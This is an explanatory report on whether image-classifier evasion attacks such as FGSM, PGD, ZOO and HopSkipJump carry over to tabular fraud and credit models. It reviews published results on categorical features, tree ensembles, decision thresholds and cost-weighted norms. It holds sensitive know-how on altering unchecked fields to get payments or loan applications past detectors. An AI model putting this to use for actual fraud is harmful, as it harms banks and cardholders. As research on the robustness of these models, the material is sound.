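# Why image-classifier evasion attacks do not carry over to transaction data

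## How image attacks work and how banks score transactions

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. Evasion does not change the model, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, consider evasion the bigger threat to payment systems because fraudsters rarely have access to a bank's training set, and even a large group of them would struggle to inject enough payments to influence a model that learns from a huge daily volume.

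Researchers developed the best-known evasion attacks on image classifiers. Banks also use trained classifiers, to decide which card payments to stop. Lunghi and colleagues cite global payment fraud losses of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. Whether the image attacks would also work on banks' classifiers depends on details of both systems.

### Attacking an image classifier

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model gives a low score to the correct label y of an input x. It does this using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or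 lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

With no limit on the changes, the attacker could simply swap in a different picture. Image attacks therefore bound the perturbation δ:

$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so bounding it by ε lets an attack change every pixel by up to ε. Other attacks bound the $L_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the $L_0$ norm, which is the number of pixels changed. All three norms are proxies for how similar two images look to a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the allowed perturbations to capture visual similarity and leave better measures of it to future research.

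The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, plus or minus, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε. Clipping then returns any out-of-range value to the valid range, which for an 8-bit image is 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. In one demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, changed the network GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of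 a deeper network to 89.4%. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people still read the altered digits without difficulty even though ε is a quarter of the pixel range.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. If the model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$, the perturbation δ adds $w^\top \delta$ to it. Choosing δ = ε·sign(w) makes every term of that addition positive, and the total is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with n even when the bound ε is fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so at ε = 0.007 the sum shifts by about 1,054m. For a payment record with thirty columns, it shifts by 0.21m. The comparison is crude because weights differ in size between models, but much of the attack's force on images comes from the number of inputs.

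FGSM trades quality for speed. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that its designers did not mean it to find the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

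Here α is the step size and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an $L_\infty$ bound, this means clipping each pixel separately.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. PGD can also generate adversarial examples for a defence called adversarial training, in which the model trains on those examples with their correct labels. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had a robust accuracy of 46%, meaning that it classified 46% of images correctly under attack. Their MNIST model's robust accuracy was more than 89%.

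### Attacks without the model's parameters

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and has to submit inputs, called queries, and learn from the model's outputs. Some attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the type of model but not its weights. How much an attacker can learn from queries also depends heavily on whether the model returns confidence scores or only a decision.

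With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise one pixel value by a tiny amount h, query the model, lower the value by the same amount and query again. The estimated slope for pixel i is

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where f is a loss computed from the returned scores and $e_i$ picks out the pixel. That costs two queries per input value. The network Inception-v3 takes 268,203 values, so one full gradient needs 536,406 queries, and an attack can take hundreds of steps. ZOO gets the bill down by updating small random batches of values, by searching first for a coarse, low-resolution perturbation, and by favouring pixels near the main object. Its results come close to those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The paper takes for granted, though, that queries are free.

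The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs only the model's final decision. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, which can be random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the model is still wrong afterwards. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged 1.2 million model calls before it settled, while DeepFool, a white-box method, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer calls are enough if the change only has to be invisible, not as small as possible. In one example, after about 10,000 calls, people could plainly see a cat where the model still reported a Dalmatian. The attack also fooled two commercial recognition models from Clarifai, though usually with larger perturbations than the standard networks required.

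A rejected step still carries information about where the boundary lies, and the Boundary Attack throws it away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put it to use. Their algorithm finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, tries B small random displacements δu around it, and averages the directions:

$$\widehat{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

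The function φ is +1 where the model misclassifies the input and −1 where it does not, so the average points roughly towards the misclassified side. The algorithm takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search, and repeats. With 1,000 queries it found adversarial examples for around 70% of CIFAR-10 images without changing any pixel by more than 8/255 of the range. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving at 25,000 queries. Later work has reduced the number of queries further, and *ADBA* (2024) reports outperforming four earlier decision-based attacks on six image models. An online image service can easily handle a thousand queries (Google's allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time), but Chen and colleagues warn that a system may treat a burst of similar queries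 as fraud.

In a surrogate attack, the attacker does most of the work on their own computer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), the attacker collects a few inputs, has the target label them, and trains a local model on the answers. The attacker then uses the local model's gradients to create new inputs in the directions where its output changes fastest, has the target label those, and trains again. After several rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the local model to produce adversarial examples for the target.

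Papernot and colleagues tested the idea on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, starting from 100 digits that they wrote on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds of expansion brought the set to 6,400 labelled inputs. The surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. When the surrogate began with 150 MNIST images instead, the target misclassified 84.24%. Apparently the surrogate does not have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are roughly where the target's are. Each round doubles the number of labels the attacker needs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to slow that growth by expanding only a fixed-size random sample after the first few rounds.

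### Two senses of "carry over"

In one sense, an attack carries over when an adversarial example made against one model fools another. This tendency is called transferability, and surrogate attacks depend on it. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

The second sense is whether a method invented for photographs, such as FGSM, produces anything useful on payment records. This report is mostly about that sense, and the answer to one question does not settle the other. FGSM could fail on payments even if two banks' detectors, trained on similar customers, made the same mistakes. In an example that involves no images, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) note in *FRAUD-RLA* that the data for a surrogate fraud detector could be old or come from a different institution,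 if the underlying patterns were close enough.

### How a bank scores a payment

Take a card payment of €300 at an electronics shop at two in the morning. The raw transaction is the payment as submitted: the amount, the time, the merchant and the card. On its own the €300 is weak evidence of anything. For one customer it is routine, and for another it is ten times the usual amount. Because cards and payment terminals have identifiers, the bank can look up earlier transactions and compute aggregated features, such as the sum spent on the card in the last day. The model then receives a row that mixes both kinds of input. A few columns might look like this:

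| Model input | Kind | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | raw | the payer's choice |
| Merchant category | raw, an unordered label | the payer's choice of shop |
| Card brand | raw | the card itself |
| Sum spent in the last day | aggregated | the card's recent payments |
| Recent fraud rate at the terminal | aggregated | payments by everyone who used the terminal |

*FRAUD-RLA*, by Lunghi and colleagues, writes a transaction as $x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle$. The attacker controls $x_c$, which includes the amount; knows but cannot change $x_k$, such as the card number; and does not know $x_u$, such as the payment history. In a white-box attack on an image, practically everything would be in $x_c$.

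The row is checked against hand-written rules, such as an upper limit on some type of payment, and by a learned model that estimates from past cases how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. In the *FRAUD-RLA* formulation, the payment succeeds only if both accept it, so an adversarial example that evades the learned model can still violate a rule.

Investigators review a small number of the most suspicious cases, which gives the bank labels for those cases fairly quickly. Labels for other transactions arrive late, because a cardholder may not notice a strange charge until the monthly statement. If nobody reports a fraud, it is recorded as a genuine payment. Customers' habits and fraudsters' methods also change over time, which is called concept drift. The bank has to keep updating the model in response, and an adversarial example that worked last month may fail against the new version.

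Fraud models also differ in how they use a customer's past transactions. Decision-tree ensembles and ordinary feed-forward networks take a single table row as input, which contains the customer's history only as aggregated features. Recurrent networks and transformers can take the whole sequence of recent transactions, in order. An attacker facing a single-row model has to produce a row that looks harmless, while a sequence model's input also includes the earlier payments.

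Lunghi and colleagues assume a fraudster who may understand how the bank builds its features but does not have the trained weights. After each attempt, the fraudster sees only whether the payment went through. In the image literature, this is called a decision-based black-box setting, and HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack would seem the natural candidates for it.

### What an image attack takes for granted

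FGSM adds or subtracts ε, so every input has to be a quantity that can be slightly larger or smaller, which a merchant category is not. An 8-bit pixel is also discrete, but its 256 levels are fine enough to treat as continuous.

The method also changes every input at once, each independently of the others. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) states the assumption that the attack is equally strong in every dimension. This is harmless with pixels, since any combination of values in the valid range is still an image, though perhaps a noisy one. In a payment record, however, changing one field can make the value in another impossible. PGD could in principle handle such constraints, because its formula does not require S to be a norm ball. S could be the set of valid records, provided someone can describe that set and project onto it.

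Attackers also have less direct control over a transaction model's input than over an image classifier's. Chernikova and Oprea (2019) point out in *FENCE* that in standard vision tasks, the pixels are both the raw data and the network's input. In many other applications, the model receives values computed from the raw data, such as a maximum, an average or a total. A fraudster cannot type in a lower daily total, and would have to find payments that produce it.

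Image attacks are judged by how close the altered picture stays to the original. Brendel and colleagues rank attacks by the median squared distance between the two pictures, and HopSkipJump's success rate counts only examples within a set distance. A thief with a stolen card has no original to match. The thief wants a payment to go through, preferably a large one, and closeness matters only as far as it helps with that.

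Finally, query-based attacks assume that the attacker can practise. ZOO and the Boundary Attack send thousands or even millions of trial images before the attacker has to rely on the final one, and a failed trial has almost no consequences. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues describe fraudsters as unable to practise this way, because each query is a payment attempt and they can lose the card if the payment is refused.

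## Discrete features and models without gradients

A neural network takes numbers as input, but a merchant category is a label. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. If the categories are electronics, groceries and travel, the electronics shop that took the €300 payment is encoded as (1, 0, 0). Suppose for now that the bank's detector is a neural network and that the attacker knows its parameters and so can compute a gradient.

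### A gradient step on a table row

FGSM with ε = 0.03 moves each of the three entries by 0.03. If the gradient points away from electronics and towards the other two, the result is (0.97, 0.03, 0.03). The network can score this vector, and the score may be low enough for the payment to pass, but no merchant category corresponds to it. The bank's own software fills in these columns, and for a real payment it always enters a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

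The natural repair is to set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. This removes the perturbation, because it gives (1, 0, 0), the original shop. Rounding gives a different category only if another entry overtakes the first. If each entry can move by at most ε, this requires 1 − ε < ε, so ε must exceed 0.5. On an image with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.5 would let the attacker turn any photograph into a plain grey square. PGD has the same problem, because its small steps stay inside the same bound. Rounding after every step doesn't help, because each step then starts from (1, 0, 0) again. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 0.1 for its gradient attack on fraud and credit models. With that bound, rounding always restores the original category.

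Other norms don't help much. Swapping one category for another costs 1 in the $L_\infty$ norm, √2 in the $L_2$ norm and 2 in the $L_0$ norm, whichever two categories they are. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that a numeric field can often fool the model at a much smaller $L_2$ distance. An attack with a tight budget therefore leaves the categories alone, and one with a budget large enough for a swap can also make very large numeric changes. (Some researchers replace the norm with a price for each change, which a later section covers.)

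An attacker can still use the gradient to rank possible category swaps and try the most promising. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradient's entries for two categories, replacing a with b changes the loss by roughly $g_b - g_a$. Attacks on transaction sequences choose token replacements in a similar way. The estimate assumes that the slope at the current input holds over a distance of 1, which it may not, so the attacker has to check each candidate on the model.

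Ordinal encoding numbers the categories 1, 2, 3 in a single column. A step of 0.03 from category 1 gives 1.03, which rounds back to 1. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) also notes that the numbering introduces an order the categories do not have, such as placing groceries between electronics and travel. One-hot encoding avoids this but adds columns. In the data that Zeng and colleagues prepared, it expanded Sparkov, a simulated card-payment dataset, from 11 columns to 75. *TabAttackBench* (2025) reports that one-hot encoding also has a significant effect on how many features an attack changes. A valid swap of one category for another changes exactly two columns, while FGSM tends to change all of them.

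He et al. run the attack in a continuous space. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a row into a short vector and the other rebuilds the row from it. The attack adjusts the vector by gradient descent, and the second network turns the result back into a row, choosing the most probable label for each categorical field so that every output has real categories. Across six datasets and three model types, the method produced far fewer statistical outliers than attacks on the original columns, but it depends heavily on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds rows. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) instead sorts numeric values into bins, so that every field becomes categorical and one method can handle them all.

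### One bound for every column

Integer fields have a milder form of the same problem. If a customer has made three payments today, a step of 0.03 gives 3.03 payments, which rounds back to three. An amount in euros and cents is also discrete, but its steps are so fine that an attack can treat it as continuous, as it can with 8-bit pixel values.

The larger difficulty with numeric features is scale. Pixels all share one range, so a single ε allows the same change to each. In a payment record, ε = 0.03 is three cents on the amount but three percentage points on a terminal's recent fraud rate, which runs from 0 to 1. In one public card dataset that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a shift of three points would be nearly eighteen times the average rate.

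Researchers usually standardise the columns first, by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A bound of 0.3 then means 0.3 standard deviations in every column. Suppose amounts have a standard deviation of €200 and a yes-or-no field is "yes" for half of all payments. The bound lets the amount move by €60, but the yes-or-no field can't change, because flipping it takes two standard deviations. If only 1% of payments are a "yes", flipping it takes about ten standard deviations. Raising the bound to two would allow the evenly split field to flip, but would also let the amount move by €400.

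Attack settings that suit data on one scale can also give misleading results on another. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested a neural network on standardised data about phishing links and network traffic. They found that single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD, which should be the stronger attack, and traced this to PGD's step size. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a column by at most 0.1, while FGSM used the whole bound of up to 0.3.

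### Why decision trees give no useful gradient

Many fraud detectors are not neural networks. Zeng and colleagues include XGBoost, which trains gradient-boosted decision trees, because such models are still commonly used in production to detect fraud.

A decision tree puts a payment through a series of tests, such as whether the amount is below €250, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. An ensemble combines the numbers from many trees, often hundreds. A gradient-boosted model adds these numbers and converts the total into a probability.

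In an ensemble of two trees, the first might add 0.6 to the score if the amount is €250 or more and subtract 0.4 if it is less. The second might add 0.5 for payments before six in the morning and subtract 0.3 for later ones. The €300 payment at two in the morning then scores 1.1, and it would score the same at €300.03 or €260. The gradient with respect to the amount is zero everywhere except at €250, where the score jumps and the gradient does not exist. Adding trees adds more jumps, but the score stays flat between them.

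FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, so when the gradient is zero, it returns the payment unchanged. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) accordingly lists CAPGD, a version of PGD for tables, as not applicable to XGBoost or to random forests, which average separately trained trees. Zeng and colleagues treat gradient attacks on XGBoost as no attack and judge its robustness from black-box attacks.

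Estimating the gradient from queries often fails for the same reason. ZOO compares the model's scores at two points very close together, and inside a flat region the scores are equal, so the estimated gradient is zero. Rajhans and Khawarev measured the effect with an index that averages a model's accuracy over perturbations from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as its 0.981 accuracy with no attack, and giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. XGBoost scored 0.362 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. Random forests were somewhat more exposed to ZOO, with an index of 0.915, because averaging many trees makes the output less abrupt.

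These figures come from single runs on 300 test examples, and the index counts every wrong prediction inside the bound, even if the altered row is invalid. Even so, the gap between 0.980 and 0.362 is large enough that a bank testing its XGBoost model only with ZOO could easily conclude that the model was safe.

### Searching the trees directly

An attacker who knows the trees in a model can evade it without a gradient. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, expressed the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each comparison in the trees becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. Constraints keep the comparisons consistent (an amount below €100 must also be below €250) and allow exactly one active leaf per tree. Another constraint requires the values of the active leaves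 to add up to a score that produces the wrong decision. The solver finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies these constraints.

The solver can handle discrete fields without difficulty. A yes-or-no column has only one meaningful comparison, usually with 0.5, and the solver picks a side. The search can be slow, however. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding some input with the desired decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Lacking a gradient still does not make a model robust, since boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool of all the models tested on a handwritten-digit task, including a deep neural network.

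Later methods no longer guarantee the smallest change. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a search that starts from an input the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original by changing the active leaf of one tree at a time. On MNIST digits, this search took 0.237 seconds per example, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver, and its perturbations were about twice the minimum size. HopSkipJump, which ignores the tree structure, took 1.8 seconds and produced perturbations more than eight times the minimum. It follows the decision boundary in small steps and can get stuck in the many corners of a tree ensemble's boundary.

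Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that adversarial examples against a given ensemble keep changing the same few features. In two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Searching those features first made the attacks 7.7 times faster on average. A payment model's vulnerability to these attacks would then depend largely on whether the payer can choose those few features.

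There is some evidence that this matters. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) ran the exact search on random forests and XGBoost models that detect attacks in network traffic. The search could change only features the attacker controls, had to keep integers whole, and had to respect a rule linking several fields (the minimum cannot exceed the mean). Within those limits the trees were robust, and a query-based attack that used scores did no better. The two models still caught 99.8% and 99.3% of the altered attack traffic at the largest perturbation size. The result surprised the researchers, and the exact search does not explain it. The limit on which features could change is an obvious possible explanation, since every pixel could change in the digit task. The same may not hold for payments, where the attacker controls different fields.

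### Surrogates and yes-or-no answers

Searching the trees requires access to them, which a fraudster normally lacks. One alternative is to attack a surrogate, a neural network that stands in for the trees. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a small network with two hidden layers to reproduce the target's probabilities, then runs a version of PGD against it for 50 steps. As checks, it measures how often the surrogate and the target agree on unaltered rows, and compares the attack with random noise of the same size to see whether the gradient contributed anything. The method needs the target's probabilities, which a cardholder never sees. It also brings back the original problem, because a surrogate's gradient can produce (0.97, 0.03, 0.03) just as a target's can.

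The other alternative is to use only the model's decisions. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to get a smooth quantity out of a model that jumps. They pick a direction θ and measure how far the input $x_0$ has to travel in it before the decision changes from $y_0$:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x_0 + \lambda \tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0\right\}$$

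The model's output f is flat almost everywhere, but the distance g to the boundary usually changes gradually with direction. The attack can therefore estimate the slope of g from queries and change direction to reduce the distance. It found adversarial examples for boosted trees within 30,000 queries. But the line from $x_0$ to the boundary passes through every intermediate value, and a categorical feature has no values between electronics and groceries.

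### Image attacks on categorical columns

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests a decision-based image attack on tabular data without adapting it to categorical fields. The target is a boosted-tree model, trained with CatBoost, that classifies network flows as harmless traffic or one of several kinds of network attack. Like payment records, the rows mix numeric and categorical fields, with two of each. Before any evasion attack, the model classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test rows correctly.

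HopSkipJump in its original form put values as high as 247,739 into the one-hot columns of a field called State, which records the state of a connection. The valid values are 0 and 1. A likely cause is scale, since one of the numeric fields is a count of bytes and the attack has no reason to use a different range for State. Silva and colleagues then ran constrained versions of the attacks that round integers and keep only the largest entry of each one-hot group. All the State values were then 0 or 1, and the attacks succeeded far less often:

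| Attack | Goal | Success without constraints | Success with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | any change of class | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump | "harmless" label | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | any change of class | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Boundary Attack | "harmless" label | 100% | 12.2% |
| ZOO | any change of class | 0% | 0% |

The "harmless" rows most resemble fraud, because a fraudster also wants one particular answer. HopSkipJump kept roughly half of its success there, and the Boundary Attack kept only an eighth. A2PM, a method designed for tabular data, got 84.5% of the malicious flows labelled harmless. It took about 0.2 seconds for the whole set, while the constrained HopSkipJump took 163 seconds.

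Silva and colleagues also propose a score that discounts altered rows for being invalid or far from the original. It cuts the unconstrained 81.8% to 0.12%, which seems fair. But on a scale from 0 (not robust) to 100, the model gets a worst-case score of 73 when testers use the original image attacks and 13 when they use the constrained attacks and A2PM. The first score is high because nearly all of the image attacks' successes are worthless. A tester who runs only unsuitable attacks and then throws out the invalid results will overrate the model.

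The constrained versions round only after the attack has finished, so rounding can undo a success when it is too late to try another candidate. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, instead correct each candidate during the attack. They round yes-or-no fields to 0 or 1 and integer fields to the nearest whole number, replace negative values with zero where a field must be positive, and set the largest entry in each one-hot group to 1 and the rest to 0. The model then classifies a valid row, and the attack continues if that row fails.

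They tested this on an XGBoost model for loan applications. Without the correction, 87.0% of HopSkipJump's values were unrealistic, as were 47.6% of the Boundary Attack's and 1.6% of ZOO's. With the correction, none of the three attacks produced unrealistic values, and each still succeeded on every application. In one case, changing the applicant's checking-account status to another category lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the rejection threshold of 0.192.

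The contrast with the network-flow results suggests that rounding during the attack works much better than rounding at the end, and Silva and colleagues propose trying it next. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the loan model had 61 columns and the flow model had four fields, so the attacks on loans had many more ways to succeed. ZOO's perfect record on the loan model is also hard to reconcile with its failure on the other tree models. The result may depend on how far apart ZOO's two test points are, since points on opposite sides of a threshold do register a difference.

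### A decision-based attack built for tables

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues designed a decision-based attack for mixed columns in *Boundary on the Table* (2025). The attack first ranks the features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It then makes random changes of growing size, mostly to the highest-ranked features, until the decision flips. A binary search between the last row before the flip and the first row after it finds a point near the boundary. Finally, the attack moves features back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

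Categories have no natural order, so the attack uses an ordinal encoding that ranks them by SHAP value. This is better than numbering them arbitrarily because a small change then swaps a category for one with a similar effect on the model. If a calculation gives a value between two categories, the attack uses the nearest permitted category.

With a step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations, the reported success rate was at least 95% on every combination of eight models and five datasets. On a credit-card approval dataset, it was 95.84% against XGBoost, 96.05% against CatBoost and 95.92% against a random forest. On three of the other datasets, including one of tic-tac-toe positions, it was 100% against every model. Kazoom and colleagues compare these results with earlier black-box attacks on credit-card approval, which succeeded between 32% and 86% of the time, but those attacks were tested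 on separately trained models with different accuracies.

The credit dataset contains card applications, not card payments. The success rates reported for it combine refusals that became approvals, which an applicant would want, with approvals that became refusals. Kazoom and colleagues describe the attack as needing few queries, but their tables count iterations, each of which can involve several queries. Against XGBoost on the credit data, the attack used all ten iterations on average. Calculating SHAP values for a black-box model takes further queries to observe how the output changes as features vary, and the paper leaves these out of its query analysis. The attack is supposed to project every change onto the set of valid rows, but the paper does not report how many final rows were valid.

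## Measuring an attack by cost instead of visual similarity

The attack by Kazoom and colleagues keeps moving features back towards their original values even after the decision has flipped. This step makes sense for a photograph, because people are less likely to notice a smaller change, but it is much less clear what an attacker gains from it when altering a payment.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) illustrates the problem with a detector whose two inputs are the payment amount, $200, and the device that sent it, an Android phone. Nobody can say how much the amount must change before the difference is perceptible, or whether switching to an iPhone is a perceptible change. Even a definition of perceptibility might not help, because if raising the amount to $2,000 gets the payment accepted, the bank loses the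 money however visible the change is.

A researcher can check a choice of ε on an image by looking at the result. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) points out that most people can tell what a photograph shows and whether it looks altered, but judging a table row takes expert knowledge. A bank investigator also sees only the payment that arrived, not the original, so the size of the perturbation does not directly affect how suspicious the payment looks.

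Some researchers keep the norm but weight each field by how closely an expert would check it. Others replace the norm with a price.

### Weighting the fields

Ballet and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who enters false information to get past a model. An expert would look hard at the applicant's salary and hardly at all at the number of pets, so the applicant should lie about the pets. They measure how perceptible a perturbation δ is by

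$$d_v(\delta) = \|\delta \odot v\|_p^2$$

where v holds an importance for each field and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Their attack, LowProFool, uses gradient descent to minimise $L(x+\delta, t) + \lambda\|v \odot \delta\|_p$, where t is the label the attacker wants and λ sets how heavily the attack avoids important fields. They had no expert to supply v, so they used the strength of each column's correlation with the label.

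LowProFool was tested on neural networks for four credit datasets, after unordered categories were dropped and other discrete fields were treated as continuous. It changed between 86% and 97% of decisions, while DeepFool, the image attack, changed nearly all of them. FGSM changed 59% on one dataset, 19% on another and none on the other two. On the German Credit data, LowProFool's perturbations were larger than DeepFool's by the ordinary $L_2$ norm (0.344 against 0.210) but about half the size by the weighted norm (0.039 against 0.076).

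The weighted comparison favours LowProFool because LowProFool minimises that quantity and DeepFool does not. It does not show whether an expert would miss the changes. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement or compared them with each other, and uses the $L_2$ norm instead. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) mentions another candidate, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how columns normally vary together.

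Correlation with the label has to stand for an expert's attention in LowProFool, though a field can matter a great deal to a model and still escape an investigator. Cartella and colleagues, who worked at Sony, separate the two:

$$n = \left\| \delta \odot \left(\alpha h + \beta\left[(1-h)(1-v) + hv\right]\right) \right\|_\gamma$$

For each field, h is 1 if investigators check it and 0 if they don't, and v is its importance to the model. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1, and γ stands for an ordinary norm such as $L_2$. At the extremes of v, the formula gives these weights:

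| | Important to the model (v = 1) | Unimportant to the model (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators check it | α + β | α |
| Investigators ignore it | 0 | β |

An attack that minimises this norm first changes the fields that affect the score and that nobody looks at. The weight β in the last cell discourages changes that don't affect the score. It doesn't reflect visibility, because an investigator would not notice a change there either. The norm therefore combines how noticeable a change is with how useful it is to the attacker.

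Cartella and colleagues also mark some fields as non-editable, such as the total a customer has borrowed in the past, and the attack leaves those fields unchanged.

### Rare fraud and the decision threshold

When Cartella and colleagues ran the image attacks as their software library supplied them, not one attempt succeeded. They had to fix this before the custom norm could matter.

The cause was the decision threshold. The rarity of fraud distorts both how a model is trained and how it is usually judged. Zeng and colleagues warn that this makes accuracy misleading. In their card dataset, where 0.17% of payments are fraud, a model that accepts every payment is right 99.83% of the time but catches no fraud. They instead use a measure that combines precision, the share of alarms that are really fraud, with recall, the share of frauds the model catches.

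A model trained on such data also tends to give low fraud scores to everything, including fraud. Banks compensate by refusing payments that score above a threshold τ well below 0.5. The library's attacks used a threshold of 0.5, so the loan application that scored 0.275 in the earlier example would already count as a success, even though its score was above the actual threshold of 0.192.

Cartella and colleagues gave all three of their attacks (the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO) the true threshold. ZOO needed a further change because the value 0.5 is built into its loss function. ZOO minimises the squared distance from the original plus a multiple of a loss f that measures how far the attack is from succeeding. If p is the model's fraud probability, the original and the replacement are

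$$f_{\text{old}} = \max\left[\log p - \log(1-p),\, -\nu\right] \qquad f_{\text{new}} = \max\left[p - \tau,\, -\nu\right]$$

With the margin ν set to zero, the old loss reaches its minimum of zero as soon as p falls to 0.5. The application at 0.275 is already below that, so ZOO would leave it unchanged. Its new loss is 0.275 − 0.192 = 0.083, which reaches zero only when the lender would accept the application.

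### From the laboratory to a production system

The main experiment used the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them rejected as too risky. Cartella and colleagues treated the rejected applications as frauds. They chose the model's threshold by maximising a score that weights recall more heavily than precision. On the validation data, adjusting the threshold this way raised recall from 38.1% to 95.2%, while precision fell from 66.6% to 42.6% and accuracy from 75.7% to 60.0%.

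The targets were the 82 applications in the test data that the model correctly rejected. Cartella and colleagues assumed that investigators would check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount. They made four fields non-editable: credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age. The field counts below are totals over all the altered applications, and every row after the first uses the correct threshold.

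| | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the original software | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with the correct threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checked fields changed, ordinary norm | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Checked fields changed, custom norm | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| Checked fields changed, custom norm and non-editable fields fixed | 228 | 418 | 153 |

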